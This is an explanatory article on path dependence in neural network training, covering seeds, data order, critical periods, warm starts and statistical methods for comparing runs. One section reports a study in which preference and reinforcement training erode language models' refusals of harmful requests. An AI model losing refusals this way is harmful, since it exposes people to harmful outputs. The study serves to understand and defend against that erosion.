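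Fixing every seed does not make two runs identical unless hardware noise is also turned off. In this experiment, that noise alone produced as much disagreement as a new initialization, so control runs meant to isolate a cause would have varied as much as the runs they were controlling for.

The saturation isn't universal. In a linear model, the one-bit change altered no test predictions, and the instability appeared only once the network had a hidden layer. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, a one-bit change led to disagreement on 0.30% of images, while varying all sources led to 0.56%. But on the larger ImageNet, the two figures were again almost equal, at 20.6% and 20.7%. All of these figures are for test images drawn from the same distribution as the training images, so they don't measure off-distribution behaviour.

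### When the disturbance comes

A one-bit change at the start of training can grow over the whole run. To find out when noise affects the outcome, Summers and Dinneen also trained 100 networks identically for a number of epochs before letting one source of randomness vary. The spread in accuracy was nearly as large when the noise started after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it started immediately, and it shrank only gradually with later starts.

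This seems to conflict with the perturbation experiments of Kwok and colleagues, in which networks were by far the most sensitive at the very start of training. But Summers and Dinneen kept the noise on throughout training and measured accuracy, while Kwok and colleagues perturbed the weights once and mainly measured the loss barrier. Kwok and colleagues also found that two networks with no barrier between them still had somewhat different internal representations, probably because such networks can get different individual examples right. So early training may determine which low-loss region a network ends up in, while later noise still changes its predictions within that region.

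Kwok and colleagues tried pushes along the gradient of a random batch, which is roughly what an extra training step would do, and pushes in random directions. At initialization, both kinds led to high barriers. Later in training, their effects differed, so a network's stability to one kind of noise does not establish its stability to another. The paper calls the effect a butterfly effect, but neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, as they would in the simplest model of a chaotic system.

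Pretrained networks were far more stable than networks trained from scratch, but more pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT taken from different points in pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the copies pretrained for 2 million steps had larger barriers than those pretrained for 20,000 or 200,000 steps.

These barriers are weaker evidence of functional differences than they appear, because two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. If the one-weight model output only w²a, without the second term, the solutions w = +1 and w = −1 would give the same output on every input, but the barrier between them would still be 1. Kwok and colleagues tried to rule out one harmless explanation, that the networks differ only in the order of their neurons, by reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. The barriers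 did not shrink, which they took as a sign of real functional differences. They acknowledge, though, that their method may have failed to find the right reordering. Reordering would also miss the equivalence in the one-weight example, since it cannot turn +1 into −1.

Their better evidence comes from averaging the outputs of an original network and its perturbed copy, which would not improve accuracy if the two gave the same outputs. For the small image classifiers, the average did better the more the two networks' representations differed, so these networks must have differed in what they computed. A larger type of image model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, did not show this trend. The test used ordinary test images, so a gain in accuracy does not establish how much the two networks would agree on unusual inputs.

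### Data that the model makes itself

In all these experiments, the data existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on a record of its own actions and the rewards it received for them, so its later training data depend on what it has learned so far.

A 2022 comment on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* predicted that the primary source of safety-relevant path dependence in future systems would be a causal link from a model's behaviour to its later training data, or to the feedback on that behaviour. The commenter's reason was that this link arises by default in reinforcement learning and in active learning, where the model helps choose its own examples. Ordinary pretraining has no such link, because a language model's predictions don't affect which text it gets next. The commenter therefore expected conclusions about path dependence to differ between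 ways of building AI, and added that step-by-step written reasoning could create the link in language models too, once they train on reasoning they wrote themselves.

For example, an agent might choose between a left and a right route to a goal, with the same reward for both. It takes the left route with probability (1 + L)/(2 + L + R), where L and R count how often it has already earned the reward on each side. This is the Pólya urn again, with routes in place of colours. In the long run, the share of left turns is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, and two runs end up 33 percentage points apart on average. The first choice alone raises the expected final share of the chosen route from a half to two thirds. If the counts instead come from a fixed dataset in which half the journeys go each way, every run approaches a share of one half. The rewards are the same in both cases,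 so the loop between the agent's choices and its counts causes all of the spread between runs.

The urn simplifies how real agents learn, and many training methods weaken the loop by making agents keep trying both routes. But the example does show that a route the agent rarely takes yields little data, so training seldom corrects what the agent would do there.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use "feedback" for a different property, one that every run of gradient-based optimization has. The loop through the data is additional, and it rules out the crossed design because agents with different initial weights generate different data, so an experimenter can't vary the initialization and hold the data constant. One workaround is to record the data from one run and train differently initialized agents on the recording. Comparing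 their spread with that of agents that generate their own data estimates what the loop adds. The estimate is imperfect because learning from another agent's recorded actions is a different training process and often a harder one.

A similar loop can run from one model to the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that the behaviour of language models may influence their successors, since text they produce ends up in later training data. Developers could probably cancel this influence with a few counterexamples for narrow behaviours that are easy to notice, but Forethought thinks that broad attitudes and goals might be much harder to change quickly. Because the earlier model's influence is in the training data D, two runs of the later model would share it, and rerunning with new seeds would not reveal it.

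### Typical draws and chosen ones

The spread over random seeds does not show what a carefully picked initialization or order could do. That is a question about reachability.

One way to choose initial weights is meta-learning, in which an outer training loop adjusts the starting weights so that ordinary training from them works well on a whole family of tasks. Researchers meta-trained 430 models of four common architectures. Performance differed clearly between architectures when training started from ordinary random weights, but the differences shrank a great deal or vanished with meta-learned weights. Some of the effects people attribute to an architecture may therefore also depend on its usual random initialization. Even with meta-learned weights, all four architectures did badly on problems far from those in their meta-training.

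For data order, the most striking claim comes from a preprint by a single independent researcher. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 9,973, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The training set had 300,000 pairs, about 0.3% of all the possible ones. LeDoux kept the examples and the initial weights the same and varied only the order:

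- With a fresh shuffle every epoch, the network memorized the training pairs but reached only 0.30% accuracy on new ones after 5,000 epochs.
- With one random order that stayed the same in every epoch, it reached 99.5% after 659 epochs.
- With a designed order, based on remainders after division by 99, it reached 99.5% after 487 epochs.
- With the pairs sorted by their answer, it never got beyond chance, even on the training pairs.

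The designed order also affected the network's internal representation. Networks can solve this task by representing numbers as waves around a circle, and here the dominant wave had frequency 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99 and rounded. The same frequency was dominant for all six seeds that LeDoux tried, each with its own initial weights and sample of pairs. No single example contains the spacing of 99, so the network can only have learned it from the order.

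LeDoux drew the second order at random, not for its content, and then repeated it. Its success therefore came from the rule for reshuffling, which is part of the training process. The comparison between sorted and designed orders is better evidence about reachability, because both used the same examples and one of them prevented learning altogether.

A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in a batch in every epoch. The main comparison therefore doesn't show whether the order of the batches or their composition matters. Shuffling the batches without changing which examples they contain would separate the two effects.

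LeDoux also compared the average gradient over an epoch with the gradients from three reshuffled versions of that epoch, and attributed about 85% of the average gradient's size to data order. The figure was similar (87%) for the network trained with fresh shuffles, where the order-dependent part points in a new direction each time and mostly cancels out. The figure is therefore informative about single epochs but weak evidence of how far apart two finished models would be.

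The headline numbers warrant caution. LeDoux ran the shuffled baseline with only one seed, and networks on such tasks sometimes grok, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap. One of the six runs with the designed order stalled at 20–25%. LeDoux thinks that an arbitrary fixed order helps here because of the task's circular structure, and that it may not help elsewhere. On the same task with a much smaller modulus of 97 and about a quarter of all pairs in the training set, shuffled runs also succeeded, taking 253 epochs on average against 230 for a fixed random order. No one seems to have independently replicated the larger-modulus result yet.

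## Deliberate causes: hyperparameters and changes made during training

LeDoux's comparison of a repeated order with fresh shuffles was between two training processes, and deliberate changes often raise the same problem. A new seed reruns the same process, but changing the learning rate, adding a regularizer (a penalty that favours some solutions over others) or changing the data alters the process itself and may give it a different inductive bias. If the new process would produce the different model whatever path training took, the difference is not evidence of path dependence.

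### Changing the recipe and changing the path

Both cases can occur in the one-weight model, whose loss (w² − 1)² has solutions at +1 and −1. Adding a penalty of 0.5w², which pulls the weight towards zero, moves the solutions to about +0.87 and −0.87. Once the experimenter removes the penalty, the weight in every run goes to the solution it would have reached without it, so the penalty affects the result only while it is applied.

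Changing the step size for even one step can permanently affect the result of training. From w = 2, gradient descent with η = 0.01 goes down to +1. With η = 0.1, the first step has length 0.1 × 24 = 2.4, which carries the weight over the hump to −0.4, and later steps take it to −1. The weight still ends at −1 if η returns to 0.01 after the first step. From the second step on, this run has the same recipe and data as the run that used 0.01 throughout, so the different endpoints are due to the first step.

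More generally, suppose training has two phases, and let h be the old setting and h′ the new one. If one run uses h throughout and another uses h′ throughout, they can differ for either reason. If the second run instead starts with h′ and then switches to h, any lasting difference must come from the path. The early L1 penalty in the 2022 exchange followed this pattern. But two laboratories with different settings keep them to the end, so predicting whether their models will be alike requires only the total difference, not the share due to the path.

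### What the model saw and when it saw it

Changing the data partway through a run introduces another confound. Suppose developers add a million safety examples halfway through one run and leave them out of another. The finished models may differ because of what the examples contained, in which case adding them at any other time would have had the same effect. They may also differ because of when the examples were added, and only this effect of timing is path dependence.

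One control is to train both runs on the same data in different orders, A then B in one and B then A in the other. Each model will still be better at whatever it was trained on last, though a little more training might remove that advantage.

Another control is a shared final phase, in which both runs train on the same further batches with the same settings, so that short-lived differences have time to die out. This doesn't equalize the training content, so it works best with a control that does, as in Mutlu's experiment with digits in reversed order.

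Researchers should always report the length of the final phase with the result, because a difference that lasts through 100 steps may not last through 10,000. The phase should also use the same settings for both runs. If one run enters it with a lower learning rate, that run has less chance to recover.

### Branch-and-hold

In their survey, Sevetlidis and Pavlidis set out a procedure for testing one change at a time, which they call branch-and-hold:

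1. Train a run to a chosen step t₀ and save everything that affects what comes next. This includes the weights, the optimizer's running averages, any averaged copy of the weights, the statistics kept by normalization layers and the position in the data order.
2. Record which examples will make up the next W batches, and the random numbers that will augment them.
3. Copy the saved state into a control branch and a treatment branch, and change one thing in the treatment branch.
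4. Take both branches through the W recorded batches in lockstep, then compare them on a fixed set of inputs. This gives an early effect.
5. Let both branches train to the end under the same rules, but without forcing them to use the same batches, and compare them again. This gives a final effect.
6. Repeat the whole procedure with other seeds and average the results.

To test the optimizer's memory, the experimenter sets the momentum to zero in the treatment branch and leaves the weights alone. With M as the metric and f as the finished model, the average treatment effect is

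ATE = E[M(f_carry) − M(f_reset)],

where the expectation runs over seeds, and both models in a pair have the same seed.

The window W should match the lifetime of the memory being tested, and Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest one to two half-lives. With β = 0.99, that is about 70 to 140 steps. Adam keeps two running averages, one of gradients and one of squared gradients, often with β values of 0.9 and 0.999. Their half-lives are then about 7 and 693 steps, so a window that suits the first is far too short for the second.

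The order-swap variant does not change the optimizer. The control branch trains on the W recorded batches in their original order, and the treatment branch trains on them in a new order. Each batch keeps the same examples, so this is the test still needed for LeDoux's result. Another variant creates three branches at the boundary between pretraining and fine-tuning. One keeps the optimizer's state, one resets it, and one resets it and also raises the learning rate gradually from a low value.

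Pairing by seed makes the estimate more precise only if the two branches keep something in common:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the branches drift apart so far that their final results are uncorrelated, the last term vanishes and pairing gains nothing.

Using few seeds also makes the confidence intervals unreliable. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use a bootstrap, which redraws the observed seeds with replacement many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting averages. With three seeds, one redraw in 27 (3.7%) consists of the lowest value three times, and the same share consists of the highest value three times. Both shares exceed the 2.5% cut from each end, so the interval runs from the lowest value to the highest. If the values come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of its mean about 25% of the time, and the nominal 95% interval then misses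 the true effect.

A claim of no difference needs even more runs. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis recommend an equivalence test called two one-sided tests, which checks separately that the average effect is above −ε and below +ε, where ε is the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −ε and +ε. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and average exactly zero. The interval then extends about 1.7 points each way with three seeds, 0.95 with five and 0.58 with ten. Even in this ideal case, three seeds, the number Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest for expensive training, could not establish equivalence to within 1.5 points.

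### A fork where nothing happens

The survey describes branch-and-hold but reports no experiments that use it. One of the outcomes it allows, the distance between the two branches' predictions, is seriously flawed because a distance is never negative and, if training magnifies tiny disturbances, will be well above zero for any change, even a meaningless one.

Based on Summers and Dinneen's measurements, if the treatment were a one-bit change to a single weight, the two branches would disagree on about 10.6% of test images for every seed. A bootstrap interval computed from these disagreement rates could not include zero, because the rates are all positive. The average effect on accuracy does not have this problem. There is no reason to expect a one-bit change to help or hurt accuracy, so the average effect should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.13 points over five pairs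 of runs.

A distance between branches therefore needs a placebo fork for comparison, an extra branch that undergoes a meaningless change at the same step as the real one. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis don't include one. The timing has to match because networks become much less sensitive to small disturbances as training goes on, as Kwok and colleagues found.

Subtracting the placebo distance is still not enough. Suppose each model ends up as one of two types, and the fork makes the branches independent from then on. The control ends as type 1 with probability p, and the treatment with probability q. The two disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), and the control disagrees with its placebo with probability 2p(1 − p). The difference between these is

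(q − p)(1 − 2p).

When p is one half, this is zero whatever the treatment does. A treatment that turned every model into type 1 would disagree with the control half the time, exactly as often as the placebo does. The solution is to fork the treatment branch too and measure how often two treated runs disagree with each other. Twice the disagreement between treatment and control, minus the disagreement within each group, comes to 2(p − q)², which is zero only if the treatment has no effect on the odds. (Statisticians call this kind of quantity an energy distance.)

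### Blurred images and small steps

The best-known experiments on temporary changes are older than these methods. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) took its idea from animal vision. A kitten that cannot see properly through one eye in its first months never fully recovers, but the same deprivation later in life does little harm. Achille and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, but for the first t₀ epochs they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. Every network then trained for 160 epochs on clean images, as many as the control.

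If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was much higher, up to three times that of the control. In another test, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and blurring late in training had little or no effect.

The kind of change mattered as well as its timing. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels left no lasting damage. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about images from noise, whereas blurred images train it to treat images as having no fine detail. This helps address the confound between content and timing, because if the damage came only from losing the first epochs, noise should have done at least as much harm as blur.

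The networks trained on clean images at different learning rates in the final phase, because the rate fell by 3% every epoch. The control started on clean images at the full rate, while a network that had first seen blurred images for 100 epochs started on them at about a twentieth of that rate. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment at a fixed rate of 0.001 and still found a critical period, though a longer one, so the falling rate can't be the whole explanation.

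Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in a different type of image network and then reset the learning rate to its initial value when the clean images began, so that the damaged network and the control had the same clean phase, including the learning rate. Most of the gap between the two networks disappeared. Higher rates after the reset generally led to better recovery. Resetting to 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs made recovery worse, because the original schedule would still have been at about 0.05 or 0.03 at those points.

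These results show that early blur has a large lasting effect when later training steps are small, but only a small effect when they are large. The size of a path effect therefore always depends on the training that follows it. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduces much of the same critical-period behaviour in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, where it depends on the number of layers and the structure of the data.

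Pawlak also degraded the images of only some classes early in training. After further training on clean images, the networks often mistook images from the other classes for members of the degraded classes. They did not confuse the always-clean classes with one another. Overall accuracy can stay high in such cases, so someone who looked only at accuracy could miss the effect of the early change.

### Warm starts and ossification

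*On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) examines what happens when a model is trained further as new data arrive, instead of being retrained from scratch. Ash and Adams trained a network on half of a dataset until it converged, then continued on all of it (a warm start). They compared the result with a network trained on all the data from a fresh random start. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network trained with plain SGD classified 51.7% of new images correctly after the warm start and 56.2% after the fresh one. With Adam, the accuracies were 74.4% and 78.0%. In a similar comparison, both networks fitted the training data perfectly.

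The final phase was the same for both networks, and the learning rate was constant, so a decaying rate cannot explain this gap. The content of the training data is not a plausible explanation either, since the warm-started network was trained on nothing that the other was not. Logistic regression lost less than a point when warm-started. Its loss has only one minimum, so the starting point should not matter once training has converged.

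Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks caught up, but they took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had recovered by overwriting what they had learned in the first round. Pawlak's reset seems to work in a similar way, and it removed the warm-start gap entirely. Ash and Adams also found a remedy that needs less computation: shrink all the old weights towards zero and add a little noise before continuing. This keeps most of what the network has learned but makes the network easier to change.

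Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a related effect in language models, which they called ossification. They trained some models on Python code from scratch and others on English text first. Pretraining usually helped a great deal. For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, it was worth about 1,000 times as much Python as the model actually had. They fitted the benefit, measured in extra characters of Python, by

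D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38,

where D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights and k is a constant. The formula holds only when Python is scarce, and it can never be negative. With over 100 million characters, the smallest models, which had 1 million weights, did better without pretraining. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data at which a model of their size gets close to its best performance.

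Hernandez and colleagues compared pretraining to a bad initialization that the model has trouble recovering from. They had not tuned the fine-tuning settings, and they acknowledged that better settings might have allowed a recovery and that large models might behave differently. Pawlak's results make it look quite likely that better settings would have allowed a recovery. However, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) describes models of several sizes and architectures losing adaptability after too much pretraining. Its theoretical analysis implies that the loss is worst when the pretraining and fine-tuning tasks are poorly matched, and that regularization may not prevent it in that case.

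### Models that pass the same tests

Ossification concerns how a model responds to further training, which tests of its current behaviour can miss completely. For example, suppose a network has two weights, u and v, and outputs uvx for input x. It outputs x both when u = v = 1 and when u = 10 and v = 0.1, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two versions. But a small training step changes uv by an amount proportional to u² + v², which is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so the second learns anything new about 50 times faster. Gradient flow keeps u² − v² constant, so the imbalance comes from the initial weights and persists through any amount of training.

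Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, looked for such differences in language models. After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses. They then apply a further stage such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely. Lu and colleagues asked whether models that look alike after SFT can respond differently to the next stage because of the data used last in their pretraining.

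The experiment started from a partly trained copy of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. This copy had seen 49 billion tokens (pieces of words). Six branches of it were each trained on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text: filtered educational web pages, web pages with a different filter, discussions of norms and AI behaviour, safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them), mathematics, or synthetic educational material. All six branches then had the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO, which did not target safety.

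The main outcome is what Lu and colleagues call refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after further training.

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%. DPO cost the web branch 32.2 points and the safety branch 24.0, so they ended at about 57% and 64%. The safety branch overtook the web branch from a slightly lower start. The same pattern appeared under other kinds of further training and in a second model family:

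| Model and further training | Refusal lost, web text last | Refusal lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, DPO on preferences scored by AI | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| OLMo, DPO on human votes | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| OLMo, reinforcement learning on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| Pythia, DPO on preferences scored by AI | 25.3 | 10.5 |

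In the reinforcement learning runs, both branches learned the task equally well, so learning less of the task does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusals. The Pythia comparison is weaker because its branches started almost 5 points apart.

This could be an effect of content alone, since the two branches saw different text. To isolate the effect of order, Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on both the safety text and the second kind of web text, in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, DPO reduced refusal by about 21 points when the safety text came last and about 36 when it came first. Both branches had the same total data and the same SFT and DPO afterward, which are the two controls needed to show a path effect. The 15-point difference between the orders was larger than the 8-point difference between safety text and web text in the main experiment.

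The order result also shows that the effect is fragile, because another 500 million tokens of web text removed the advantage of the safety text. The most recent text mattered most here, unlike in the blur experiments, where the early epochs did. The effect survived SFT on 100,000 examples, but nobody has tested it with more.

The other branches separate the effect of the safety text from the effect of extra training in general. With no additional pretraining, DPO removed 37.8 points, so even web text helped a little. Mathematics and the second kind of web text gave no more protection than the first kind. Text about norms gave no consistent protection either, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. This suggests that the model was probably not just copying refusal phrases. But the branch trained on synthetic educational material ended with a refusal rate statistically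 indistinguishable from the safety branch's. Safety text was the most consistent of the six across the three sets of requests, but it wasn't clearly the only kind that worked.

### How alike the branches were

Lu and colleagues describe their branches as matched after SFT because none differed significantly from the safety branch. With three seeds per branch, that is weak evidence of equality, and the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.46. An overall test across the six branches gave F = 3.3, above the 5% threshold of about 3.1 for 18 runs in six groups, so by this test the branches already differed.

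An equivalence test would have been the right test to use. The p-value for the web and safety branches was 0.069. If it refers to the 1.3-point gap between 89.5% and 88.2%, the 90% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 2.4 points. The two branches would then count as equivalent with a margin of 3 points but not 2. This hardly weakens the main result, because the gap is much smaller than the later difference and in the opposite direction.

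A more serious concern is that the seeds varied only from SFT onwards, so all three runs in a branch shared the same additional pretraining. If that stage had produced an unusual model by chance, all three runs would have inherited its quirks, and the error bars would not show it. Averaging normally avoids this problem, but only when each run has its own fork. A placebo here would be a second web branch trained on a different sample of the same pages. Lu and colleagues did something close to this when they rebuilt the safety branch with a single pass through its text instead of 2.3 passes. DPO removed about 24.4 points from the rebuilt branch, compared with 23.6 for the original safety branch and 32.8 for the web branch in the same set of runs. This makes a chance explanation unlikely.

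It is also unclear whether the difference was undetectable from behaviour before DPO or the tests were too coarse to detect it. The tests counted each response as either a refusal or not, and nearly 90% were refusals, so a model that only just refused would score the same as one that refused firmly. Measuring the probability of refusing might have revealed a difference before DPO. When Lu and colleagues looked inside the models, they found that DPO changed the weights of both branches by almost the same amount, and that a measurement along the internal direction associated with refusal did not clearly separate the branches. No behavioural test could have detected the difference in the two-weight network, but that hasn't been established for these models.

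The effect shrinks when the fork comes later or the model sees less safety text. When Lu and colleagues waited until 504 billion tokens to fork the model, the same 500 million tokens of safety text gave only 3.0 points of protection, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across three seeds. Forking after 4 trillion tokens gave about half a point. With the early fork, 50 million tokens of safety text still had a clear effect, but 5 million had almost none. The share of training therefore seems to matter more than the absolute amount. One per cent of 4 trillion tokens would be 40 billion, and nobody has tested that much safety text.

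The protection did not make the model safer in every sense, since the harmfulness of the two branches' outputs, as measured by a separate classifier, differed weakly at most. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on general ability. On tests of flattery and other traits, the ranking of the branches changed depending on how Lu and colleagues scored the answers.

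## Differences in loss and behaviour, on and off the training distribution

Comparisons between runs depend on the choice of measure, as did the ranking of Lu and colleagues' branches. Two trained models with the same average loss can disagree on particular inputs, and models that agree on inputs from the training distribution may differ on inputs outside it.

### Two models with the same score

To compare runs by loss, researchers average it over inputs from the training distribution, then compute the variance of that average across runs. They often use accuracy instead, because it is easier to interpret. To compare runs by their predictions, they use the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models f and f′ give different answers:

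D = P(f(x) ≠ f′(x)).

A common measure off the training distribution is accuracy on a diagnostic test, a set of inputs on which the rules a model might plausibly have learned give different answers.

Suppose two models each answer 90 of the same 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get the same ten wrong, they never disagree. If their mistakes don't overlap at all, they disagree on 20 questions. Mistakes that fell independently would lead to disagreement on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of questions. In general, if the error rates are e₁ and e₂, then

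|e₁ − e₂| ≤ D ≤ e₁ + e₂.

Two models that are almost always right on a test must therefore agree on almost all inputs like those in the test, but they may disagree on other inputs. The two solutions of the one-weight model are an extreme case.

### Lucky seeds

Two training runs can differ in accuracy on a finite test set even if the models are equally good, because one may happen to do better on the particular examples in it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separated this kind of luck from real differences by training small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 60,000 runs for each of four training lengths.

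After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Jordan then split the test images into two halves of 5,000. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so almost none of their advantage carried over to new images.

Errors on different images were also nearly independent. For one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If the two successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly. The observed figure was 21.83%.

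This near-independence makes it possible to calculate how much of the variance is luck. Let n be the number of test examples and εᵢ the share of runs that get example i wrong. Independent errors alone would give test accuracy a variance of (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). Any variance above that reflects real differences between models, which Jordan estimates as

σ² = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)].

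For the networks trained for 64 epochs, the observed standard deviation in accuracy was 0.149 percentage points. Independent errors alone would produce 0.145, which leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.03. After only 4 epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 and the real one was 0.52. Longer training removed nearly all the real differences in accuracy.

Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large, but the estimated real standard deviations were 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the variation in BERT-base therefore came from how well each copy happened to suit the test examples, unlike in BERT-large. Dodge and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning many copies and keeping the best. On this evidence, that advice works for BERT-large, which they used, but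 with BERT-base it would mostly select the copies that happened to suit the validation examples.

The same reasoning applies to the experiment in which Summers and Dinneen changed a single bit. Two runs can differ in accuracy only through images they classify differently. With 10.7% disagreement on 10,000 test images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation in accuracy of up to √(0.107/20,000), or 0.23 percentage points. The measured standard deviations were between 0.21 and 0.26 points, so the runs may have had practically the same true accuracy, even though they disagreed on individual images.

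A property called calibration explains why equally accurate runs often disagree. If runs are calibrated, then among the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. In a task with two classes, if a share q of runs put an image in the first class, calibration means that the image belongs to that class with probability q. A run then misclassifies the image with probability 2q(1 − q), which is also the probability that two runs disagree about it. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate. In Summers and Dinneen's networks, both were around 10%.

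Calibration also gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy on a two-class test varies by chance between runs. If there are no real differences between runs, the variance of test accuracy is roughly the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. Jordan checked this on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the observed standard deviations almost perfectly. For a test with 1,000 examples and a 10% error rate, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point gap between two seeds is weak evidence that the models differ in quality.

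### Ten seeds of a language model

Pretraining a language model takes far more compute than training a small image classifier, so studies repeat it far fewer times. *PolyPythias* has the largest set of repeated pretraining runs in this section, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The paper tested the models on multiple-choice questions in subjects such as school science, and measured stability as the standard deviation of a score across seeds. At each size, most runs had very similar accuracy.

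The individual answers were less so. As a measure of agreement, *PolyPythias* uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On the science questions, kappa between a seed and the original run ended at about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, and a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Kappa had peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The paper suggests that this early agreement was an artefact of all the models starting out with the same wrong answers. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar early convergence and divergence in the probabilities that models assign to words.

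The paper also compares each model's answers partway through training with its own final answers. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, this kappa was also about 0.5. By this measure, a model's answers 7% of the way through training were about as informative about its final answers as those of a fully trained model from another seed.

Two of the ten runs at the largest size, seeds 3 and 4, did much worse than the rest. Their training loss had spikes, and their accuracy dropped sharply. Someone who had trained only three of these ten seeds would have had a 47% chance of missing both. Ten runs are also too few to establish how common such failures are, since two failures in ten are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

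The failing runs looked unusual before their scores fell. *PolyPythias* summarizes each checkpoint by statistics of its weights, such as their size and variance, and fits a model that sorts the checkpoints into five states. Most runs passed through the states in order, but the two failing runs entered one state early and later jumped back to earlier ones. Even so, forecasts of final accuracy from these states became reliable only after about 120,000 steps, 84% of the way through training.

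### The same odds in every run

Hubinger cited work by Mingard and collaborators as evidence for low path dependence. Carlsmith noted that this work is compatible with disagreement between runs. Its measurements also allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement to expect.

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S. P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that gradient descent finds f, and P_B(f | S) is the probability that random weights produce f, given that they fit S.

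Mingard and colleagues defined a function by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually 100 inputs, so that they could count functions. In the main experiment, a network learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images. The 100 test images have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible labellings. The researchers trained the network a million times, stopping each run as soon as it fitted all the training images. Randomly drawn weights would almost never fit all 10,000 images, so they estimated P_B by sampling from a Gaussian process, which approximates very wide networks with random weights.

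The probabilities matched closely but not exactly. The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities of each labelling usually differed by less than a factor of ten. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) had reported a similar match for two other variants of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences that depended on the optimizer and batch size.

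Even with a perfect match, two independent runs would produce exactly the same labelling only with probability Σ P(f | S)², which would be about 3% if 30 labellings shared 90% of the probability equally. The labellings differ only slightly, though, because the trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, so two of them can disagree on at most 3.8% of the images on average.

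In the one-weight model too, training and random sampling can reach each solution with similar probabilities even though individual runs end at different solutions. When the starting weights have mean 2, 97.7% of training runs end at +1. Drawing weights from the same distribution and keeping only those extremely close to a solution gives 98.2% near +1. When the mean is 0, both methods give each solution exactly half the time, so they match perfectly even though the spread of 50% is the highest possible.

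Matching odds are still evidence for closed-form inductive bias, the last of Hebbar and Hubinger's eight properties, because P_B alone predicts how often each function will appear. But Mingard and colleagues drew their test inputs from the same datasets as the training inputs, and in such a test the one-weight model's two solutions would count as a single function.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Jordan's near-zero figure for real differences did not hold when the test data changed. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the real standard deviation of accuracy was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan found high variance on all three shifted test sets and had no explanation for it.

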